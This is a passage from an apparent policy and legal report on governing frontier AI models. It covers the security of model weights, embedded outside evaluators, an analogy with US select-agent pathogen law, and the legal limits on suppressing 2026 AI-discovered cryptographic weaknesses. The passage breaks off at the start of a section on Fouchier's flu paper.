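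Better software won't solve the problem if the data centres themselves are insecure. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* describes a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose authors toured a large American data centre with former special forces soldiers. They learned of attackers stealing intellectual property from a technology company's AI data centre. They also described, with the details removed, an attack that might cost $20,000 and shut a $2 billion site for six months or more. One author warned that companies might be unable to upgrade some existing sites to the necessary security standard.

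In-house models may need the strongest protection, because they are often more capable than anything on sale and may lack the safeguards of a public product. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a security standard that expressly covers these models and would stop at least level 4 attackers, with technical and financial help from the government. It credits OpenAI with accepting in its safety policy that a model used only in-house may need more security than a closed model sold to the public. Most companies' policies do not mention this.

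### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, a few outsiders have had more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had received access similar to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope.

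The evaluators can publish, with limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. METR's earlier work suggests how these limits may work in practice. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's review of an Anthropic risk report from February, drew on five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In another review, METR (2026) read the complete text and assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were justified. Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but an outside reviewer could tell them whether the omissions seemed reasonable.

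Anthropic compared its new evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, which is only partly right. A bank examiner works for a regulator, can demand documents by law and can trigger penalties, but usually keeps the findings confidential. METR's staff can tell the public far more, yet they are inside the company because Anthropic invited them. If they found that the weights were badly protected, they could say so, perhaps without the technical details, but they couldn't order the company to fix the problem or stop using the model.

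Each evaluator also gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems methodically. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The same attempt would be more serious against an organisation whose staff had inside access to Anthropic.

In June, officials told CAISI, the government's civilian AI-testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. Analysts thought security agencies would be much less likely to share results with the public, so embedded evaluators may become the main source of independent information about the strongest models.

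### Government facilities and escrow

Some people want the state to do much more to guard the weights. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the leading AI companies operate like ordinary technology firms when the country should treat them as strategic national assets. He considers disclosure rules useful but inadequate against Chinese espionage, and notes that secure data centres take years to build while models improve in months. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that companies should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

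The mildest version would leave the weights with the company but require it to meet a security level. The government could share classified intelligence about who is trying to steal them, which no company can collect itself. A stronger version would move the most dangerous models into government-run facilities, with government guards, networks and staff vetting. Research would probably slow down, partly because many of the companies' engineers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get security clearance.

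Government custody is not automatically safer. HSF Kramer cites news reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and criminals and states soon used one of them in attacks that disrupted hospitals and shipping companies around the world.

Escrow is another possibility. In ordinary software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. This arrangement would be a poor way to contain a dangerous model, because the company would keep its own copy and the agent's copy would give thieves a second target. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key would make more sense, since the company could not then load the model without the agent's agreement. Split keys could therefore control when a company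 starts to use a model, but they would protect much less against theft from a model in daily use, because the weights have to be decrypted while it runs.

All of these arrangements assume that the state can be trusted with the model. A government with custody of Mythos would have a tool for breaking into almost anyone's computers, including those of its critics. Anthropic has used its control of its models to resist military uses it objected to, including mass domestic surveillance. Relying on this check is awkward, because nobody elected the company and a less scrupulous one might agree to such uses, but a government-run facility would remove it.

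The NSA has the expertise, but it is an especially awkward custodian because it also breaks into foreign systems, which gives it a reason to keep a useful flaw open when a bank or hospital would want it closed. The United States faced a similar worry with atomic weapons in 1947 and initially gave custody of them to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. For AI, the best arrangement is probably to leave the weights with the company under a compulsory security standard and have a civilian agency inspect them. The agency would need to report to Congress, and any official use of the model against people in the United States should need a court's approval.

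### Duties that a holder does not have

No federal statute sets a minimum level of security for model weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they protect unreleased weights, and to follow that framework, but developers choose the level of security themselves. A developer that aimed only to stop ordinary criminals could probably comply by describing those defences accurately.

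Reporting requirements also have gaps. The August framework had no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release, even though the Hugging Face breach had just shown that such harm was possible. A company that uses a model to find a serious flaw in someone else's software has no general duty to tell the owner or the government. The executive order created a clearinghouse to check such flaws and coordinate repairs, but companies join it voluntarily.

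A holder that can no longer keep a dangerous model safe generally doesn't have to hand it over or destroy it. If a start-up with a model like Mythos went bankrupt, the weights might be its most valuable asset, and the bankruptcy trustee would have a duty to get a good price for its creditors. The government could review a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but an American buyer with weaker security and no interest in vetting its customers could probably buy the weights without government approval.

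## Dangerous pathogens: how US law moved from controlling transfer to controlling possession

An American laboratory that gives up a dangerous pathogen such as anthrax must destroy it or transfer it to another registered laboratory, and must document what it did. AI companies have no similar duty. Congress created the pathogen rules in 2002. For the six years before that, the law controlled only transfers.

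### Larry Wayne Harris and the missing offence

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist who inspected wells and tanks for a laboratory company in Ohio, spent $300 on *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague. The Los Angeles Times article *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria* reported that Harris had used the company's certification without permission. The supplier, a collection of microorganisms in Maryland, mailed three vials.

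Harris then pestered the supplier about the order until its staff became suspicious and alerted the authorities, who found the vials in the glove compartment of his car. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, they also found rifles and blasting caps at his house. The bacteria had lost much of their potency, but prosecutors were shaken to learn that no federal law restricted possessing them.

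Prosecutors could charge Harris only with fraud, for claiming that the order was for the company. In April 1997 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation. The Cincinnati Enquirer reported that the court also banned him from obtaining germs except at approved laboratories, which made him subject to a possession rule that applied to nobody else. The rule soon proved useful, when Harris was arrested again in Nevada in February 1998. The Justice Department (1998) moved to dismiss the new charges within days but continued to pursue him for violating his probation.

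A 1989 statute made it a crime to possess a pathogen or toxin for use as a weapon, but prosecutors had to prove that purpose. Burnham (1999), in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America*, told Congress how difficult this was for the FBI. Thomas Leahy, arrested for shooting his stepson, had apparently made the poison ricin in a basement laboratory. Prosecutors struggled to show that he meant to use it, and obtained a guilty plea only after investigators found a different poison mixed with a solvent in a spray bottle. Thomas Lavy drove into Canada with guns, $98,000 in cash and a container of ricin, but possessing the ricin was not in itself a federal crime in the United States.

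Someone who privately keeps an AI model that is very good at hacking is in much the same position today, because prosecutors generally need evidence of an attack, an attempt or a conspiracy.

### The 1996 act and the holders it missed

After the Harris case, Congress included a section on pathogens in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. The resulting rule took effect on 15 April 1997 and covered transfers of roughly 40 "select agents", the microorganisms and toxins that officials considered most dangerous. Senders and recipients had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Burnham said that someone who repeated Harris's order would now commit a misdemeanour.

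The rule's gaps were clear within two years. At a hearing published as the House Committee on Commerce's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999), the chairman, Fred Upton, noted that the rule did not cover people who grew bacteria from natural sources or who had them before April 1997. Laboratories also had no duty to report a theft. Officials had expected 200 to 300 facilities to register, but only about 120 had. Upton suspected that many laboratories were ignoring the rule, though the estimate may have been too high. Officials would struggle to prove a breach unless they caught someone sending or receiving an agent.

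Controls on transfer do not cover a company that trains its own AI model, just as they do not cover a person who grows bacteria at home, because neither needs a supplier. BIS's former control on model weights had this gap.

Bart Stupak, a Democrat on the committee, was wary of going further. He asked who would pay to give medical laboratories the security of nuclear weapons sites, and whether they would "just drop the work". He also pointed out that laboratory staff, not terrorists, had committed the crimes involving these agents.

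### The 2002 act

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians, and five people died. Congress responded that October with the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred some people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from having select agents. A few weeks later, a senator complained at a hearing that individuals could still possess dangerous pathogens "with very few restrictions".

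Both chambers passed broader bills in December with strong bipartisan support, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). These became the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which required registration to possess, use or transfer a select agent. Knowingly possessing one without registration is now punishable by up to five years in prison.

| What someone does | 1995 | After April 1997 | Under the 2002 act |
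|---|---|---|---|
| Orders plague bacteria from a supplier | No registration needed | Both sides must register | Recipient must be registered, and officials must approve the transfer |
| Keeps the vials in a car | Lawful unless meant as a weapon | The same | Crime without registration |
| Grows a select agent at home | Lawful unless meant as a weapon | The same | Crime without registration |
| Discovers a theft from a laboratory | No duty to report | No duty to report | Must report immediately |

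The act would have stopped Harris, but it might not have stopped the anthrax letters. The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had sent them, though he died before any trial. His research would have given him a good reason to work with the bacteria under a registration system too.

### How the Select Agent Program works

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. Its list in 2024, the year covered by the latest annual report, included Ebola virus, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease virus and several crop pathogens. To register, a laboratory must specify which agents it wants, where it will keep them, what work it will do and who will have access. Inspectors visit the laboratory before it receives a certificate, which it must normally renew every three years.

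A registered laboratory still needs approval to add a room or change its research aims, and officials approved 960 amendments to registrations in 2024. A few experiments need separate permission, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. Nobody may keep the product of such an experiment without that permission.

The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access to the pathogens and repeats the check every three years. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had approval. That year the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred from access, including seven who were in the country unlawfully and six with serious convictions. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

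Officials can inspect unannounced, and carried out 196 inspections in 2024. They did not suspend or revoke any registration, but referred one organisation for investigation over its inventory and other records.

Laboratories must report a theft, loss or release immediately. According to a copy of the agriculture department's rule on CustomsMobile, they must also submit a form within seven days, with an estimate of the quantity stolen or lost. In 2024 they reported nine losses and no thefts. Eight of the losses resulted from record-keeping errors, such as staff using up a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory recovered the material.

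The 273 reported releases were less serious than the term suggests, because it covers any accidental exposure at work. 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment, and nobody fell ill. Unregistered organisations reported 190 of the releases. These organisations include hospital laboratories, which may handle a patient's sample on an open bench before they know what is in it.

An unregistered laboratory that identifies a select agent in a sample doesn't break the law by receiving that sample. It must notify the federal select agent programme, and then either register, transfer the sample to a registered laboratory, or destroy it.

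### The cost to research

Scientists did not generally oppose registration. A representative of the American Society for Microbiology, which had more than 42,000 members, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2001) that the society had supported registration for possession since 1999. Its condition was that the rules not hinder legitimate research or the diagnosis of disease.

There is some evidence that they did. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) studied published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. The number of papers and researchers grew after 2002, but each million dollars of American funding produced far fewer papers, which made research roughly two to five times as expensive by this measure. New buildings and equipment, not just paperwork, may account for part of the increase.

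Registration can also be slow. At the start of 2024, 12 applications were pending from earlier years, two of them from 2019. Officials approved one of those two during the year, and the other applicant withdrew. The number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew over the decade to 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which leaves open whether the rules had made the work less attractive.

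The programme's safety record counts in its favour. Since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illnesses among the general public. Registered laboratories have also continued to develop tests and treatments. But serious incidents were rare before 2003 too, so the programme is probably not the only reason for this record.

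Delays would do more damage in AI than in pathogen research, because a model would probably be obsolete after a two-year wait for a licence, while plague would still be worth studying. An AI licence would need short deadlines, perhaps with temporary permission if officials missed them.

### What would count as the listed item

Congress would almost certainly need to pass a new law to license the possession of AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that the health department was unlikely to try using the 2002 act to regulate models that help people make pathogens, and that courts would probably reject the attempt.

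The new law would have to define what requires permission to possess. A law can list plague bacteria by name, and a laboratory can identify them with a standard test. Regulators could learn little about an AI model's abilities from its name, and those abilities can change when its developer fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. Congress could instead restrict models by capability, such as the ability to pass a fixed set of hacking tests.

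Developers often discover such a capability only after training, so the law could borrow the rule for unregistered laboratories. A developer could train a model freely, then have a few days to register, secure or delete it if tests showed it had the capability. But a hospital has to identify an infection to treat the patient, whereas a developer could avoid registration by not testing for hacking. The law would therefore also have to require tests, probably for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

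Even a list of pathogens is hard to keep accurate. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed a charge of possessing ricin because a faulty cross-reference had left the poison out of the criminal provision, and Congress had to correct the law. In July 2026 the government adopted a policy on high-risk biological research that focuses on potential consequences "rather than a limited list of pathogens", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. That policy governs research, not possession, but it suggests a fixed list had become too narrow.

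Laboratories can ask officials to exempt a weakened strain, and AI developers would probably want the same for models with safeguards. This would be risky if the exemption covered the weights, because a thief might remove the safeguards. The rule on drug-resistance experiments is a better one to copy. Under a similar rule, a developer would need permission before training a registered model specifically to find and exploit software flaws.

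### Inventories and deletion

An inventory can miss a theft of bacteria, because a thief could take a trace from a vial, grow more elsewhere and leave the number of vials unchanged. Model weights are much easier to copy, and copying them requires no laboratory or special skill. The original stays in place, so an estimate of the "quantity lost" would mean very little.

A count of legitimate copies would also go out of date quickly, since a company makes new ones whenever it loads the model onto more machines. A more useful record would list the computing clusters that may hold the weights, the accounts that can read them and the people with the decryption keys. Inspectors could compare this list with records of who had opened the files and how much data had left the network. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of certain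 models and how they protected them, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Deletion is harder to verify. Inspectors may visit a laboratory before it leaves the pathogen programme, but they can't prove that nobody kept a vial. In 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, in a storage room near Washington.

An AI inspector could watch a company wipe its known machines and backups. If the weights were encrypted, the company could also destroy every copy of the key, which would make the encrypted files useless wherever they were. Neither step would affect an unencrypted copy that an employee had already taken.

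The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has reached settlements requiring companies to delete models they developed with illegally collected data. These settlements depend heavily on the companies' honesty. If executives had to swear that they had deleted a model, prosecutors could at least charge them for lying, as they could charge Harris for lying about the order.

### Who would inspect

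In 1999, according to Stupak, the CDC clearly did not want to police laboratories. It was a research agency with little experience of regulation, and it valued its good relationship with the scientists it would have to inspect. CAISI, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, would face a similar conflict. A licensing regime would also need people who could assess data centre security and officials with the power to suspend a company's registration.

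The FBI could screen the companies' staff as it does for laboratories, and this part of the system would be fairly easy to copy. The pathogen checks don't exclude all foreigners, so they would disrupt a company much less than the June order did. They exclude most nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, but China is not on that list. A routine records check would also be unlikely to expose a spy with no criminal history.

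The government's own laboratories have to follow the rules too, and about 13 per cent of the organisations registered to possess dangerous pathogens are federal. AI licensing should also cover models held by government agencies, especially if those agencies help to decide what private companies may keep.

### Large companies and downloaded models

The comparison works best for the few companies that train frontier models. Officials already know who most of them are, and their largest data centres are hard to hide. Inspecting perhaps a dozen companies would take far fewer visits than inspecting 230 organisations, although each visit would be more complicated. Registration would also give inspectors a legal right to examine how companies such as Anthropic store their weights. Such examinations currently depend largely on the companies' consent.

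It would do much less to control findings and know-how. The pathogen programme controls organisms and toxins, not what scientists know about them, a limit that mattered in the dispute over publishing research on H5N1 bird flu. Similarly, a company could register its model correctly and still hold an unregistered list of serious software flaws.

The comparison with pathogens fails almost completely for published models. Few people can obtain Ebola virus, and fewer could grow it without endangering themselves, but anyone with enough storage can keep a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Requiring a licence for a popular model could turn thousands of harmless users into offenders, and officials would have to search private computers to find them.

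Congress could instead require developers to register a dangerous model while it is still private and to get approval before publishing it. Like an export control on published weights, this would not stop a foreign company such as Moonshot from publishing one. For pathogens, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 at least obliges other countries to adopt their own controls.

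## The 2026 cryptographic findings and the law on privately held knowledge

Registering laboratories does little to control what scientists know, and the most serious capability that AI companies disclosed in 2026 was knowledge of weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found these weaknesses separately. Cryptography scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and it lets a browser check that a bank's website is genuine.

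The US government asked both companies to pause this kind of research. It probably couldn't have ordered them to, because most American secrecy law covers the government's own information. The main exception concerns nuclear weapons.

### What the companies disclosed

In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. An ordinary software patch is therefore unlikely to fix them, and the usual remedy is to move to longer keys or a different scheme. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes these standards for civilian use.

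The companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They kept their methods secret and did not name the affected schemes or give the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates might have helped a competitor work out which model was responsible.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how serious the findings are. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that they had not broken RSA-2048, a scheme used in online finance. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. These accounts would fit a finding that makes an attack possible with much less computing power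 than experts had assumed, but still more than most attackers have.

Some early coverage confused these findings with four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, as thezvi explains in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The papers' main result is a method a future quantum computer could use to attack the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. In theory it is faster than any known method, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses, so Anthropic could publish it safely.

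Even this harmless result leaked early. Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the government. The day before publication, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson claimed to know about the main paper and posted a hash of its title. The hash, a string of characters, hid the words but would let him prove later that he had known them. Somebody had worked out the title by the next morning.

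Defensive measures can also reveal information. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used scheme. The move may be a clue to what the companies found, or it may be ordinary caution.

### The request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their cryptographic research. According to Faisal's summary, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted a small, dedicated team in close contact with it to do any further work. Officials were reportedly also considering rules that would require researchers to have security clearances and give the NSA a first look at their findings.

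Accounts differ on whether the companies stopped. Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed the request when Faisal wrote, and VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that the joint statement appeared to confirm that the two companies were still running encryption tests.

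The statement is weaker evidence than that. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and a company could keep doing this while pausing the search for better attacks on a particular scheme. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their internal and commercial models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the internal safeguards apply to most employees, the companies have partly limited this work to small teams, as the NSA wanted.

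The companies argue that adversaries will make similar discoveries even if they themselves slow down. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing a discovery but opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within national borders or a handful of AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies have an interest in continuing their research. Still, two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could probably find them too.

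The case for a pause depends heavily on the risk of theft. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have recently proved hackable. A company that stops once it knows a scheme is weak has less worth stealing than one that has developed a practical attack. Defenders also get most of the benefit from learning that a scheme is weak, since they can start replacing it without knowing the most efficient attack. American and British authorities had aimed to finish the move to post-quantum schemes by the start of 2031. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, has now moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

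Replacing a scheme will not protect messages someone has already intercepted. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, so a stolen method of breaking the old scheme could still do damage long after it is replaced.

But a pause on all cryptographic research would also stop companies from testing the post-quantum schemes that organizations are moving to. Anthropic's November papers lowered its long-term confidence in one family of these schemes and raised it in another, which is useful to know before a switch that will take several years. A group of more than 20 cryptographers urged AI companies to share which schemes had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into attacking them. A narrow pause on turning known weaknesses into working attacks would keep most of this benefit. The NSA may have meant a pause of this kind, but it hasn't published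 its request.

### The NSA's reasons to keep a flaw secret

Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, partly because its code-breakers benefit from unfixed flaws and partly because of its record. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a NIST standard. Encryption uses random numbers to make keys that nobody can guess, so someone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

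Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) recalls this history and reports that Representative Thomas Massie thinks AI will inevitably find the NSA's backdoors. In 2015, the House voted 383 to 43 for Massie's amendment to stop NIST from consulting the NSA to alter standards, but Congress dropped it from the final bill.

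An older case is closer to that of Anthropic and OpenAI. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard found a powerful general method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered and published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the story in 1994.

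IBM kept a major cryptographic finding quiet for well over a decade without a court order. Its silence helped preserve an American lead in code-breaking, but it left other designers less able to protect their ciphers.

The NSA's conduct in December 2026 was more reassuring, because it urged operators of sensitive government systems to move immediately to standards that the weaknesses do not affect. The agency could still benefit from keeping the details secret, since foreign targets that are slow to switch will remain vulnerable. Outsiders have little information for judging its motives. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that people who know the findings have had to promise secrecy and that they risk losing access to further information if they speak. NIST, which has no code-breaking mission, had published only one statement by 4 December, and it contained no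 technical details.

### Why the government could not simply classify the findings

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classifying national security information. An official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. The information must also fall into a category listed in the order, and officials must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security.

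The cryptographic findings probably meet the last two conditions. As far as outsiders know, they do not meet the first, because private-sector employees made them with private models. Officials cannot change this by declaring that the government controls the findings. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, and the NSA did not originate these findings.

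Telling the government about a finding does not change this. The NSA can classify its own analysis of what Anthropic told it, and an official who leaked that analysis could go to prison. But an Anthropic researcher who had never held a clearance could still describe the original finding at a conference.

The historian David Kahn had trouble with the government over both its information and his own. Reason's *Before the NSA Honored Historian David Kahn, the FBI Investigated Him* (2026) reports that in 1953 the FBI investigated Kahn, then a 23-year-old army reservist, for mailing Army cryptography manuals to a fellow hobbyist. Kahn told the agents that the material contained nothing cryptographers didn't already know. This was a weak defence, because the manuals belonged to the Army even if others knew their contents. In the 1960s the NSA tried to stop Kahn from publishing *The Codebreakers*,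 a history of cryptography. The book was his own work, and it came out in 1967.

People can, however, agree to secrecy that the government could not impose on them. Anyone who receives a security clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had published it without the review he had agreed to. The government had not claimed that the book contained classified information.

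This makes the rules the NSA was reportedly considering more important than they look. If a company's researchers accepted clearances and worked with classified NSA material, the agency could classify much of what they produced. If the NSA paid for the work, the results would be information the company had produced for the government. A company that agreed to this might need permission to publish its own discoveries or share them with foreign employees.

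Section 798 of title 18 of the US Code might go further. It makes it a crime to disclose classified information about the codes and ciphers of the United States or a foreign government. It defines classified information as anything a government agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution on national security grounds, and it doesn't mention who owns the information. Prosecutors could argue that the NSA may therefore designate a private finding about a cipher the government uses. This argument seems to be untested, and a judge would probably read the statute more narrowly to avoid a conflict with free speech. Even on the broad reading, the statute would forbid disclosure but not research.

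### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can review the application. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison, and one who obeys can claim compensation.

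In 1978, the NSA had a secrecy order issued against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. Both orders drew protests, and the government lifted them within months.

Neither inventor would have received an order without applying for a patent, and a company that has found a weakness in a cipher has little reason to apply. American courts do not allow patents on mathematical ideas as such, and a granted patent would publish the method the company wants to hide. Anthropic can instead keep its finding as a trade secret for as long as it likes.

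After the Davida episode, the NSA relied more on persuasion. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. In 2026, the NSA went further and asked companies to stop doing the research.

### The exception for nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using them to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists.

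The government has used this power against a private company. In 2001, the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, an Australian firm's method of enriching uranium with lasers. The firm could keep developing it, but under government secrecy rules.

An AI company could hold Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act without knowing it, because a hydrogen bomb design would qualify even if a model worked it out from public physics papers. A method for breaking ciphers would not qualify, so Congress would have to pass a comparable statute to cover it.

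In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) regard the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They favour strict limits on AI, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. But they warn that a classification scheme would be a "prior restraint", a government ban on publishing something before it appears. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional. The government generally has to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, a test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

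### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and authorised tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy stifled debate more than it protected anyone. The editors sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data, and the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication.

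Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled on the injunction's merits. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much the same design, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue.

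The government would have found it harder to get an injunction against Anthropic or OpenAI. Warren could rely on a statute that covered Morland's article, but no similar statute covers cryptographic findings. The NSA and two other agencies had also announced on 2 December that the recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", which would have been awkward to explain to a judge applying the Pentagon Papers test. The government could have replied that the threat was low only because the methods were secret, but it would have had to prove this, probably by showing the judge the methods in a closed hearing.

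Hansen's letter also illustrates a practical limit of injunctions, which bind only the parties to a case and the people working with them. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their findings separately, so an order against one would have been of little use without an order against the other, and neither order would have stopped a researcher in Beijing. A delay of a few months might still have been worthwhile, because defenders can use the time to replace a weak cipher. Delay in the hydrogen bomb case offered no similar way to protect cities.

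### Bernstein's encryption program

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence, because publication would make it available to foreigners. Mark and Scher wrongly describe Snuffle as a tool for identifying security flaws.

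Bernstein sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code is speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. She also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The government then moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the EAR, and Patel ruled against the new rules too. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline for a final decision, and were not subject to review by a judge.

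The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before the rehearing could take place, the government relaxed its export rules in January 2000. Bernstein challenged the remaining restrictions, but Patel dismissed the case in 2003 after government lawyers gave assurances that they would not enforce the rules against research like his.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but that judges should consider what the code can do. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is closer to code-breaking because it involved a hacker magazine that had posted a program to defeat the encryption on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. The judges were enforcing a 1998 copyright law in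 which Congress had banned trafficking in such programs.

Nobody can be sure how a court would treat a cryptographic finding, but legal protection would probably weaken as the material shifted from explaining the finding to readers toward instructing a computer.

| What a company publishes | Nearest cases | Likely free-speech protection |
|---|---|---|
| A paper describing the weakness | *The Progressive*, Pentagon Papers | Strong, unless the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable |
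| Source code that demonstrates it | *Bernstein*, *Junger* | Considerable, though a court would weigh what the code can do |
| A finished program that decrypts other people's messages | *Corley* | Limited, if Congress had banned such programs |
| The weights of a model that can find more weaknesses | None | Uncertain, perhaps very little |

Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech, since nobody uses trillions of numbers to explain an idea to another person. They compare weights to object code and read the *Bernstein* panel as denying it protection, but the panel expressly left that question open.

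Whether a person or a model made the discovery probably makes little difference. A researcher who writes up a finding is a speaker, whatever tool produced the finding. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people create with a language model as human speech, but they are less sure about a model that acts without a human speaker. A company might therefore have a weaker claim if its model published a finding without anyone at the company asking for it.

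### The Dutch licence for Fouchier's flu paper

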